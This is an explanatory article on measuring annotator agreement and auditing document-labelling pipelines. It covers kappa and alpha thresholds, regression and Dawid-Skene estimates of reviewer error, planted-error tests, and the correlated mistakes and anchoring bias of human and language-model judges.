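The overall agreement score was 82 to 83, but agreement varied widely between types of document. Scientific articles follow standard templates, while many annual reports have their own designs. The annotation software automatically shrank boxes to fit the text, which made their edges agree, but annotators drew the edges of tables and pictures by hand. Drawing by hand can't be the main reason for low scores on tables, because annotators agreed almost perfectly on tables in scientific articles.

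The figures for titles are the least certain. If titles are as common on the triple-annotated pages as elsewhere, those pages contain only about 100 of them, spread across six document types. Pfitzmann and colleagues also left out invoices and receipts, so the results are weak evidence of how well annotators would agree on those.

DocLayNet describes agreement between people as a natural upper bound on a model's accuracy, but its own results contradict this. The detection model YOLOv5 scored 86 on tables and 83 on titles, above the human range for both. If two people each get a random 20% of yes-or-no labels wrong, they will agree with each other 68% of the time, but a model that is always right will agree with either of them 80% of the time. A model that beats human agreement may therefore have averaged out the annotators' random mistakes, though it may also have learned their shared habits.

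### Comparing 0.74 with 0.974

The RVL-CDIP audit's 0.74 and the much higher 0.974 for the Bangla government forms measure different things. Larson and Leach calculated Fleiss's kappa on their volunteers' checks of 1,500 pages from five categories: resumes, letters, memos, emails and handwritten pages. Azad and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between each form's annotator and the expert who then reviewed it.

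The paper mentions no step that hid the first labels from the expert, so the agreement score of 0.974 is best read as a measure of how much the expert left unchanged. It also doesn't explain how boxes were matched or how missing ones were treated, which affects any kappa for this kind of work.

Converting both scores to percent agreement makes the gap look smaller. Chance agreement is about 15% for the Bangla dataset's mix of 26 kinds of form element, so a kappa of 0.974 means the expert kept about 98% of the labels. In the audit, about 12% of the labels in the five categories were wrong. If the volunteers gave yes-or-no answers and rejected about that share of the sample, chance agreement was about 79%, and a kappa of 0.74 means they agreed on about 94% of the pages.

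Dependent review probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap. Even if the expert missed half of the annotators' errors, as the Swedish census office would have assumed, the corrected kappa would be about 0.95. The question annotators are asked matters more. Larson and Leach's annotators judged whether pages from related collections contained sensitive personal data, which is a more concrete question than whether a document is a letter or a memo, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.918.

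The high overall score for the Bangla forms could also hide low agreement on one category. Azad and colleagues report that annotators often confused ordinary fields with inline ones, where the blank is part of a sentence. Labels for inline fields make up only 1.6% of the elements, so the expert could have changed every one of them and still kept 98% of all labels.

### What agreement cannot show

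Annotators can agree perfectly and all be wrong, as with the British dates. A model's suggestions tend to raise agreement even when they are wrong, and training the annotators can have a similar effect. DocLayNet's annotators had to pass exams that compared their boxes with those of one member of the core team, and 8 of the 40 failed. This made the labels more consistent, but any odd habit of that person could have become the standard.

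Kappa can't distinguish label noise from label bias either. In the example with 45 joint yeses and 45 joint noes, suppose the first annotator now says yes and the second says no in all ten disagreements. The table of counts shows that the first annotator is consistently more generous, but kappa hardly changes, from 0.800 to 0.802.

Low agreement between annotators can result from a vague rule, carelessness or a real difference of view. A vague rule tends to produce disagreements about one kind of document, and clarifying it should remove most of them. Careless errors are more scattered, and the same person may label the same document differently the next time. If annotators understand the rule, give the same answers when asked again and can explain them, they probably see the document differently.

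James notes that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. For example, two hurried annotators may both take the bottom-right number on every invoice as the total.

### Testing the usual cut-offs

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Scores from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". For alpha, the common thresholds are 0.67 for acceptable agreement and 0.80 for good agreement.

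These labels can be misleading. In the worked example, 90% agreement is "substantial" when relevant documents are common and "moderate" when they are rare. The label also depends on the coefficient. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reports 95% raw agreement, a kappa that counts as moderate and an AC1 of 0.945, and applies the same scale to both coefficients. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls the scale inappropriate for AC1. For example, two people who each say yes to a random 10% of documents, without reading any, will have an AC1 of about 0.78, which counts as "substantial" on the scale.

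The number of documents and annotators also affects how an agreement score should be interpreted. With 100 documents, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.44 runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". In Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst's simulations, the average score rose as they added annotators, even with the amount of error held constant. A team of eight could therefore pass a threshold that two equally careful annotators would fail.

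A fixed threshold is also unsuitable because the agreement needed depends on what the labels are for. A kappa of 0.6 may be acceptable for a large training set if the disagreements are random errors, but it would be too low for a gold standard used to distinguish two models whose scores differ by one percentage point.

### How to report agreement

A useful report needs more than one coefficient, but most of the extra work is in the planning:

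1. **Collect independent labels.** Annotators should work without seeing model suggestions or each other's answers, and the team should calculate agreement before any discussion. It should also fix the list of categories and the main coefficient in advance, so that nobody can pick whichever gives the best result.
2. **Publish the counts.** The full table of who chose what lets readers calculate any coefficient and see whether the disagreements lean one way. For extraction, the report should also give the required overlap and explain how it treats missing boxes.
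3. **Break the figures down by category and document origin.** In *IPO-Mine* (2026), three people sorted images from companies' stock-market filings. Alpha was 0.91 overall and 1.00 for telling charts from logos, but 0.79 for telling infographics from "other". For invoices, the breakdown should include the supplier's country and whether the page is a scan. A team can add extra examples of a rare category, but should report them separately because they change the chance term.
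4. **Give confidence intervals.** One method is the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws a new sample from the labelled documents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The computer should draw whole documents rather than single fields, or whole suppliers if many invoices share a template, because errors on the same page or template tend to occur together.
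5. **Read the disagreements.** *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.71 for 24 types of web page, just above the usual threshold. Its authors then went through the labels by hand and found full agreement on 73% of the texts, partial agreement on 19% and none on 8%. They traced 32% of the cases with no agreement to kinds of text that the guidelines didn't cover well, which told them which rules to write next.

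Someone who knows what the data is for should also read a sample of the labels everyone agreed on, to look for shared conventions.

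## Separating the effects of reviewers, documents and the model

An agreement score can show that reviewers differ, but not whether one is unusually strict, whether some received harder documents, or how often the model's suggestion determined the label. To separate these effects, a company has to control who reviews which documents and what they see on screen. It should set this up before the review starts, because statistical analysis can only partly correct for a poor design.

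### Random assignment and overlap

Suppose one reviewer marks 40% of 200 emails as relevant, and a colleague marks 20% of another 200. If the software assigned the emails at random, the gap is very unlikely to be luck. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{200} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.045$$

so a gap of 20 percentage points is about 4.5 standard errors.

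Without random assignment, a gap between reviewers may reflect differences in the documents they received. Offices often send difficult cases to senior staff. In continuous active learning, the early batches contain far more relevant documents than the last ones, so a reviewer who joins near the end will look strict. To separate these effects, the company can assign just a tenth of the work at random, leave specialists with their usual documents for the rest, and compare reviewers only on the randomly assigned tenth.

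Some of the random documents should go to two reviewers. Two people can each accept 30% of their emails and have different ideas of relevance, which only shared documents will reveal. Sharing also makes the comparison more precise, because both reviewers judge the same easy and hard documents. Suppose the two reviewers above had read the same 200 emails and disagreed on 50, with the first accepting 45 of those and the second accepting the other 5. The gap would still be 20 points, but now about 6.2 standard errors, from the same total of 400 decisions.

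The Irish barristers shared 10% of their documents with a fixed partner. Rotating partners would be safer, because two people who drift in the same direction will keep agreeing with each other.

### A regression with a term for each influence

Once the decisions are in, a mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate several influences together. For reviewer *i* and document *j*, a suitable version is

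$$\log\frac{P(\text{relevant})}{P(\text{not relevant})} = a + d_j + r_i + (g + h_i)\,s_{ij}$$

- *a* sets the chance that an average reviewer accepts an average document with no suggestion on the screen.
- $d_j$ is how relevant document *j* looks to everyone.
- $r_i$ is how generous or strict reviewer *i* is in general.
- $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the screen suggests "relevant", −1 if it suggests "not relevant" and 0 if it suggests nothing.
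- *g* is the average pull of a suggestion, and $h_i$ is how much more or less than average reviewer *i* follows it.

The left-hand side is the log-odds, so adding the same amount to it changes the probability a lot in a doubtful case and very little in a clear one. Suppose an email has a 30% chance of acceptance. A generous reviewer with $r_i$ of 0.5 raises this to 41%, and a "relevant" suggestion with a pull of 1 then raises it to 66%. If the email already had a 98% chance, the two together would add only 1.5 percentage points.

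Statisticians call $d_j$ and $r_i$ random intercepts and $h_i$ a random slope. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive text, recommends considering such effects even for less subjective tasks, because several labels from one person are not independent. Treating them as independent was the weakness in the email politeness results described earlier.

The regression assumes that the reviewers' values of $r_i$ follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width from the data. This leads to partial pooling, in which the estimate for each reviewer moves towards the team's average, and moves furthest for reviewers with few documents. For simple acceptance rates, the calculation is roughly

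$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{reviewer's rate} + (1-w) \times \text{team's rate}, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

where *n* is the number of documents the reviewer has judged, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single decision, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the reviewers' true rates. Suppose the team accepts 30% of documents and the true rates typically differ from this by 5 points. A newcomer who accepts 10 of 20 documents gets an estimate of 34%, while someone who accepts 200 of 400 gets 47%.

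Without pooling, a large team will nearly always seem to contain an outlier. If 20 reviewers all apply exactly the same standard, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to differ significantly from it at the usual 5% level.

Two limitations matter more than the choice of software. First, a model tends to suggest "relevant" for documents that really are relevant. Reviewers would often choose that label without the suggestion, so *g* can include agreement that the suggestion did not cause. The estimate of *g* is trustworthy only if the software hides some suggestions at random. Second, $r_i$ measures distance from the team's average, so a convention that the whole office shares is counted in the baseline *a* instead.

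Chew and colleagues apply this kind of regression to labelling errors, with predictors such as an item's ambiguity and length. One of their definitions of an error is a label that departs from the consensus, and the other is a label that the annotator later rejected on reading their own explanation. The second definition is useful for finding slips, since it doesn't count a considered minority view as a mistake.

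The regression can also show that comparing reviewers isn't worth much effort. *AMEL* (2026) used one to study how earlier messages bias the judgements of 12 language models. Differences between the models accounted for 2.6% of the variation and differences between items for 6.6%, leaving about 91% unexplained by either. A company that found such a pattern among its reviewers would gain little by replacing the strictest one.

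### Estimating each reviewer's errors

A single number for strictness doesn't show which mistakes a reviewer makes. An error matrix does, because it gives the probability of each label for each true category. Here is an invented one for a generous reviewer:

| True category | Marks as relevant | Marks as not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 95% | 5% |
| Not relevant | 40% | 60% |

Calculating this directly requires the true categories. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate both at once, originally to recover patients' true answers from several recorded ones, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Their algorithm works as follows:

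1. Give each document a provisional probability for every category, such as the share of reviewers who chose it.
2. Treat these probabilities as the truth, and calculate how common each category is and how often each reviewer gives each label to documents in it.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probabilities for each document.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that document *i* belongs to category *k* is proportional to

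$$\pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(\text{label that } m \text{ gave} \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of documents in category *k* and $\theta_m$ is reviewer *m*'s error matrix. Suppose 30% of documents are relevant, and two reviewers with the matrix above accept an email that a third reviewer, who is right 90% of the time, rejects. A majority vote would make the email relevant. The algorithm gives it only a 21% chance, because acceptances from generous reviewers are weak evidence.

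*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators have different error patterns, and describes an extension, GLAD, that also estimates how difficult each item is. The method needs more labels as the number of categories grows. With RVL-CDIP's 16 categories, each reviewer's matrix contains 240 separate probabilities, too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred labels.

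Multiplying the reviewers' probabilities in step 3 is valid only if the reviewers make mistakes independently of one another, given a page's true category. Shared habits violate this assumption. For example, four reviewers might sort 1,000 pages into letters and memos, and all correctly label 450 letters and 450 memos. The other 100 pages are memos on headed paper, which three reviewers call letters and only the fourth calls memos.

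The algorithm starts with a 75% probability that each of these 100 pages is a letter, and after one round the probability is 99.9%. The three mistaken reviewers end up with almost perfect error matrices, while the fourth, who was right every time, appears to mislabel 18% of letters. Even with the correct answers for 20 of the pages, the algorithm still classifies the other 80 as letters with more than 99% confidence, because nothing in its data distinguishes memos on headed paper from other memos. Someone would have to notice the pattern and set it to estimate error rates for headed paper separately.

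Knowing each reviewer's overall error rates doesn't solve this either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with dependent language-model judges. A calculation that uses the correct error rates but assumes the judges are independent gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1. The paper models the connections between judges explicitly, which can help when only some judges err together, but not when all of them make the same mistake.

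### Planted errors and hidden suggestions

A company can measure how often reviewers accept wrong suggestions by planting errors. The software replaces a correct value with a known wrong one in a random sample of documents and counts how often reviewers fix it. Someone must then restore the correct values before the documents go to payment or training.

Planting only typing errors makes reviewers look much better at finding errors than they are. A team may do this because a program can easily produce typing errors by swapping two digits. If 30 of every 100 real errors are typing errors and the other 70 are errors of meaning, reviewers with the detection rates from the emissions experiment (82% for typing errors and 31% for errors of meaning) will catch about 46. Their measured detection rate in a test with only typing errors would be 82%.

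Planted errors should therefore resemble the model's real ones, in roughly the same proportions. The best way to identify the real errors is to compare the model's output with a sample of documents that people labelled without seeing suggestions. Writing a convincing wrong vendor name takes someone who knows the suppliers, and this is probably the main expense. Reviewers become more suspicious when they notice planted errors, so a test with many such errors will overstate how vigilant reviewers normally are.

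The small random sample with hidden suggestions recommended earlier is needed to measure what reviewers would have done without a suggestion, because planted errors can't show this. The software should still calculate and store the hidden suggestions. Suppose the model suggests "relevant" for 1,200 emails. Reviewers label 80% of the emails relevant in the 1,000 cases where they see the suggestion, and 60% in the 200 where they don't. Seeing the suggestion has then raised agreement with it by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7.

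The 20-point difference may be an improvement or a distortion. If an expert who sees no suggestions finds 70% of such emails relevant, the reviewers' acceptance rate is 10 points too low without the suggestion and 10 points too high with it.

The software must choose at random which cases to show without the model's suggestion. Some products leave a field empty when the model is unsure, but comparing those documents with the rest would mix the effect of the suggestion with that of difficulty. Reviewers would also learn that an empty field means a hard case.

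### Correcting totals with an independent sample

Companies often use labels to estimate an overall figure, such as the share of emails that are relevant or of invoices with the wrong vendor. A large number of model labels can make that estimate precise but wrong. Errors that lean in one direction are especially harmful when they affect one group more than another, as *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows with a simulated medical trial whose true effect was 1.0. An annotator with random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were more accurate overall but missed adverse events in only one group of patients, and produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

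A small independent sample can correct such totals. In the simplest version, the model labels all *N* documents and people label a random *n* of them without seeing the model's answers. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \text{model label} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (\text{human label} - \text{model label})$$

with 1 for "relevant" and 0 for "not relevant". Suppose the model marks 12% of 100,000 emails as relevant. In a sample of 500, an expert accepts 40 that the model rejected and rejects 15 that it accepted. The net difference is 25 emails, or 5 points, so the corrected total is 17%, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

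The expert's 500 labels alone would have given a margin of 3.3 points, so adding the model's 100,000 labels narrowed the margin only about as much as 150 more expert labels would have. The model's labels would have helped more if the model had agreed with the expert more often.

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes better use of the same number of human labels by choosing which documents people label. The method is more likely to select a document when the model has low confidence in its answer, and it weights each human correction by one divided by that document's chance of selection. A further setting reduces the model's influence if its labels are poor.

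The method was tested on five quantities, including the share of left-leaning news articles and the effect of hedging words on how polite a request seems. Human labelling alone would have needed 30% to 319% more labels to match the precision the method reached with 500 human labels. The simpler method, which used a purely random sample and relied fully on the model, sometimes did worse than not using the model at all.

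A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 90% of trials. Intervals based only on GPT-4o's labels did so in 0 to 90% of trials, depending on the quantity being estimated. The 0% was for headlines about global warming, where GPT-4o's labels gave the wrong direction for the relationship even though GPT-4o agreed with people more on this subject (kappa of 0.57) than on the other two.

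Correcting a total doesn't correct the individual labels. The company in the example now knows that about 17% of its emails are relevant, but not which ones the model missed, so it can't retrain the model on the corrected figure. The method also treats the human labels as correct, as Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge, so any convention shared by the people who label the sample will bias the corrected total too.

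### Why a second check may add nothing

Many teams respond to doubt about a label by having another person check it. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose a label has a 90% chance of being correct, and a check passes 95% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. After one pass, the chance that the label is correct is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.95}{0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.3} = 96.6\%$$

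If a second, independent check also passes the label, the chance that it is correct rises to 98.9%. If the second checker always makes the same decision as the first, perhaps because both learned the job from the same person, the chance stays at 96.6% however many such checks follow. In that case 3.4% of passed labels are wrong, about three times the 1.1% that the company believes.

Real dependence lies somewhere between these extremes, and among language models it is strong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

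$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The shared errors were also skewed towards one label, with the models wrongly choosing "contradiction" in half of them.

*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to distinguish inspecting, where someone is shown the existing label and asked whether it is right, from relabelling, where someone is asked for a new label and the two are compared. The method, also called JABER, keeps a probability for each combination of two unknowns: whether the label is correct, and whether a shared bias is influencing the checkers. It then selects whether to accept the label, inspect it, relabel it, send it to an arbiter or leave it unresolved, based on the expected cost of each option.

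In a simplified version of their equation, the probability that a label passes inspection is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pm w + b)}}$$

where *w* is the checkers' ability to tell right from wrong, with a plus sign for a correct label and a minus sign for a wrong one, and *b* is the pull of any shared bias towards the existing label. With *w* at 1 and no bias, correct labels pass 73% of the time and wrong ones 27%. If a bias of 2 is active, wrong labels pass 73% of the time too. Inspection then can't separate a wrong label that benefits from the bias from a correct label without it.

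Suppose the label again starts with a 90% chance of being correct, and there is a 30% chance that the bias is active. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, repeated inspections will raise JABER's estimate that the label is correct to 95.5%, and it will stay there. A method that treats the inspections as independent would keep raising its estimate, even though the label is wrong. Relabelling can change JABER's estimate further, but only if the bias affects relabelling and inspection to different degrees, so a new label from a colleague who follows the same convention would not help.

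The reported gains are modest. In simulations with one bias, JABER lowered the expected cost of checks and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. When mistakes were expensive, planning several checks ahead saved 10.05% compared with planning one. On 40 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, JABER cost 2.67% less than the version that tracked correctness and bias separately and 16.99% less than the one that planned a single check ahead. All three made no errors, and neither did a simple rule of relabelling and then going to an arbiter if the labels differed. The rule cost 44% more than JABER, though both cost only about a thousandth of a yuan per claim.

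JABER also requires users to know its parameters in advance, including how reliable each kind of check is and how strongly each bias affects it. For FEVER, Yang and colleagues estimated these from 16 other claims. In one test on health questions, they estimated that new labels were 72.7% accurate, when the actual figure was 80%. JABER left every case unresolved, although relabelling everything would have been cheaper as long as new labels cost little. An office with an undetected convention is unlikely to know how strongly that convention affects its reviewers.

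Two of the other tests are more useful for planning an audit. On LLMBar, a set of difficult comparisons between AI answers, follow-up checks supported 68.8% of correct choices and 68.5% of wrong ones, so they did almost nothing to tell the two apart. On LLMJudge, which concerns search relevance, checks supported correct labels about 17 points more often than wrong ones, but the new labels contained more errors than the originals. A reviewer who is good at spotting wrong labels may therefore be a poor choice for replacing them. Both results come from small trials that any team could run on a few hundred of its own labels, without adopting JABER.

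### Language models as auditors

A language model is a cheap second reviewer and isn't subject to fatigue, but an earlier judgement can shift its ratings, much as it can shift a person's. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a low earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight models gave ratings 0.03 to 0.71 points lower in this condition than without the extra information.

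They then used 441 messages from a real compliance system, each with a human label. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the system's errors when it didn't see the system's label and 11.3% when it did. For messages the system had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead, and it switched to that label in 17 of the 167 cases it had otherwise got right. The prompt with the label also included an attempt number, so the label may not account for the whole effect. All of these models are older than today's best.

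A warning to ignore the earlier information prevented the loss of accuracy on the compliance messages but made no useful difference in a separate test on one summary. Kapetanovic and colleagues advise leaving the earlier judgement out of the prompt. This is much easier than hiding it from a person who works in the same software all day.

Before a model replaces a reviewer, a company should test whether it is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing it with at least three people on 50 to 100 items:

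1. Leave out one person and see, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the others.
2. Test whether the model does at least as well overall, with an allowance for its lower cost. They allow 10 points against crowdworkers and 20 against experts.
3. Repeat this for each person. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On nine of their ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to the more common case where different people labelled each item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that disagreement doesn't rise by more than a tenth. Of 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 datasets, 35% passed with a standard prompt and 47% with each model's best prompt. The test often needed only about 100 items.

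One of their datasets consists of small photographs with known correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but few people share a mistaken convention about what a frog looks like, so the result doesn't show how well the test works when annotators do share a mistake.

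Both tests measure how well a model agrees with the people it would replace. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when labels are categories, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score. If the test used the thirty annotators who read British dates month first, a model that did the same would pass easily, and one that read the dates correctly would probably fail. Omar and colleagues describe shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. They also found in simulations that a model that follows the larger of two groups usually passes, so they suggest testing within each group if the smaller group's view matters.

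Adding a second model offers less protection than it appears to. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false statement as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false statements that each accepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5% of the time if they aren't. Choosing models from different developers made little difference in their experiments. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairs from the same family both accepted 8.4% or 9.8% of false statements, depending on the method, and pairs from different families accepted 8.9%.

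They also propose a check that needs no labels. Each model judges a statement and its opposite, such as "this invoice is dated before 1 April" and "this invoice is dated on or after 1 April". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But the check can't detect a consistent mistake. Two models that misread 03/04/2026 as 4 March will accept the first statement, reject the second and pass the check.

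### What an audit costs, and how reviewer scores can do harm

One sample can serve several of these purposes. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 invoices a month, and each takes one minute with the model's suggestions or two minutes without them. Each month, 300 random invoices also go to a second reviewer who sees no suggestion, and then to an expert who sees neither the suggestion nor the other answers. This adds 20 hours, or 12% of the team's time. The team can then measure how much the suggestions change the labels, estimate the error rate, and build a test set that the model hasn't influenced. The extra time will be several times higher if people also have to draw a box around every field.

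A team that can't do all of this should keep the expert's blind sample and drop the rest. The regression and the error matrices explain differences between reviewers, but only the expert's labels can reveal a convention that all the reviewers share, and only if the expert knows what the data is for.

The same 300 invoices give very little information about individual reviewers. With 20 reviewers, each would have about 15 invoices in the sample, and someone with a true error rate of 10% could easily make no errors one month and three the next. A monthly ranking of reviewers would therefore mostly reflect chance. After a year, with 180 invoices each, the margin of error would still be more than 4 percentage points either way.

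More data would make the reviewers' scores more precise but not fairer. The reviewer who correctly recognised memos on headed paper got the worst error matrix of the four, and more pages would only have confirmed that result. If reviewers lose bonuses or shifts because of low scores, such a reviewer will learn to label these memos "letter". Agreement will then rise, and the company will lose its only sign that something was wrong.

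Some accountability probably helps, as it seems to have done with the people who checked death certificates. It is fairest to hold reviewers accountable for their answers on planted errors and on documents that an expert has judged without knowing who gave which answer. An unusual score on anything else is a reason to read that reviewer's disagreements with colleagues and ask for an explanation before anyone decides who was wrong.
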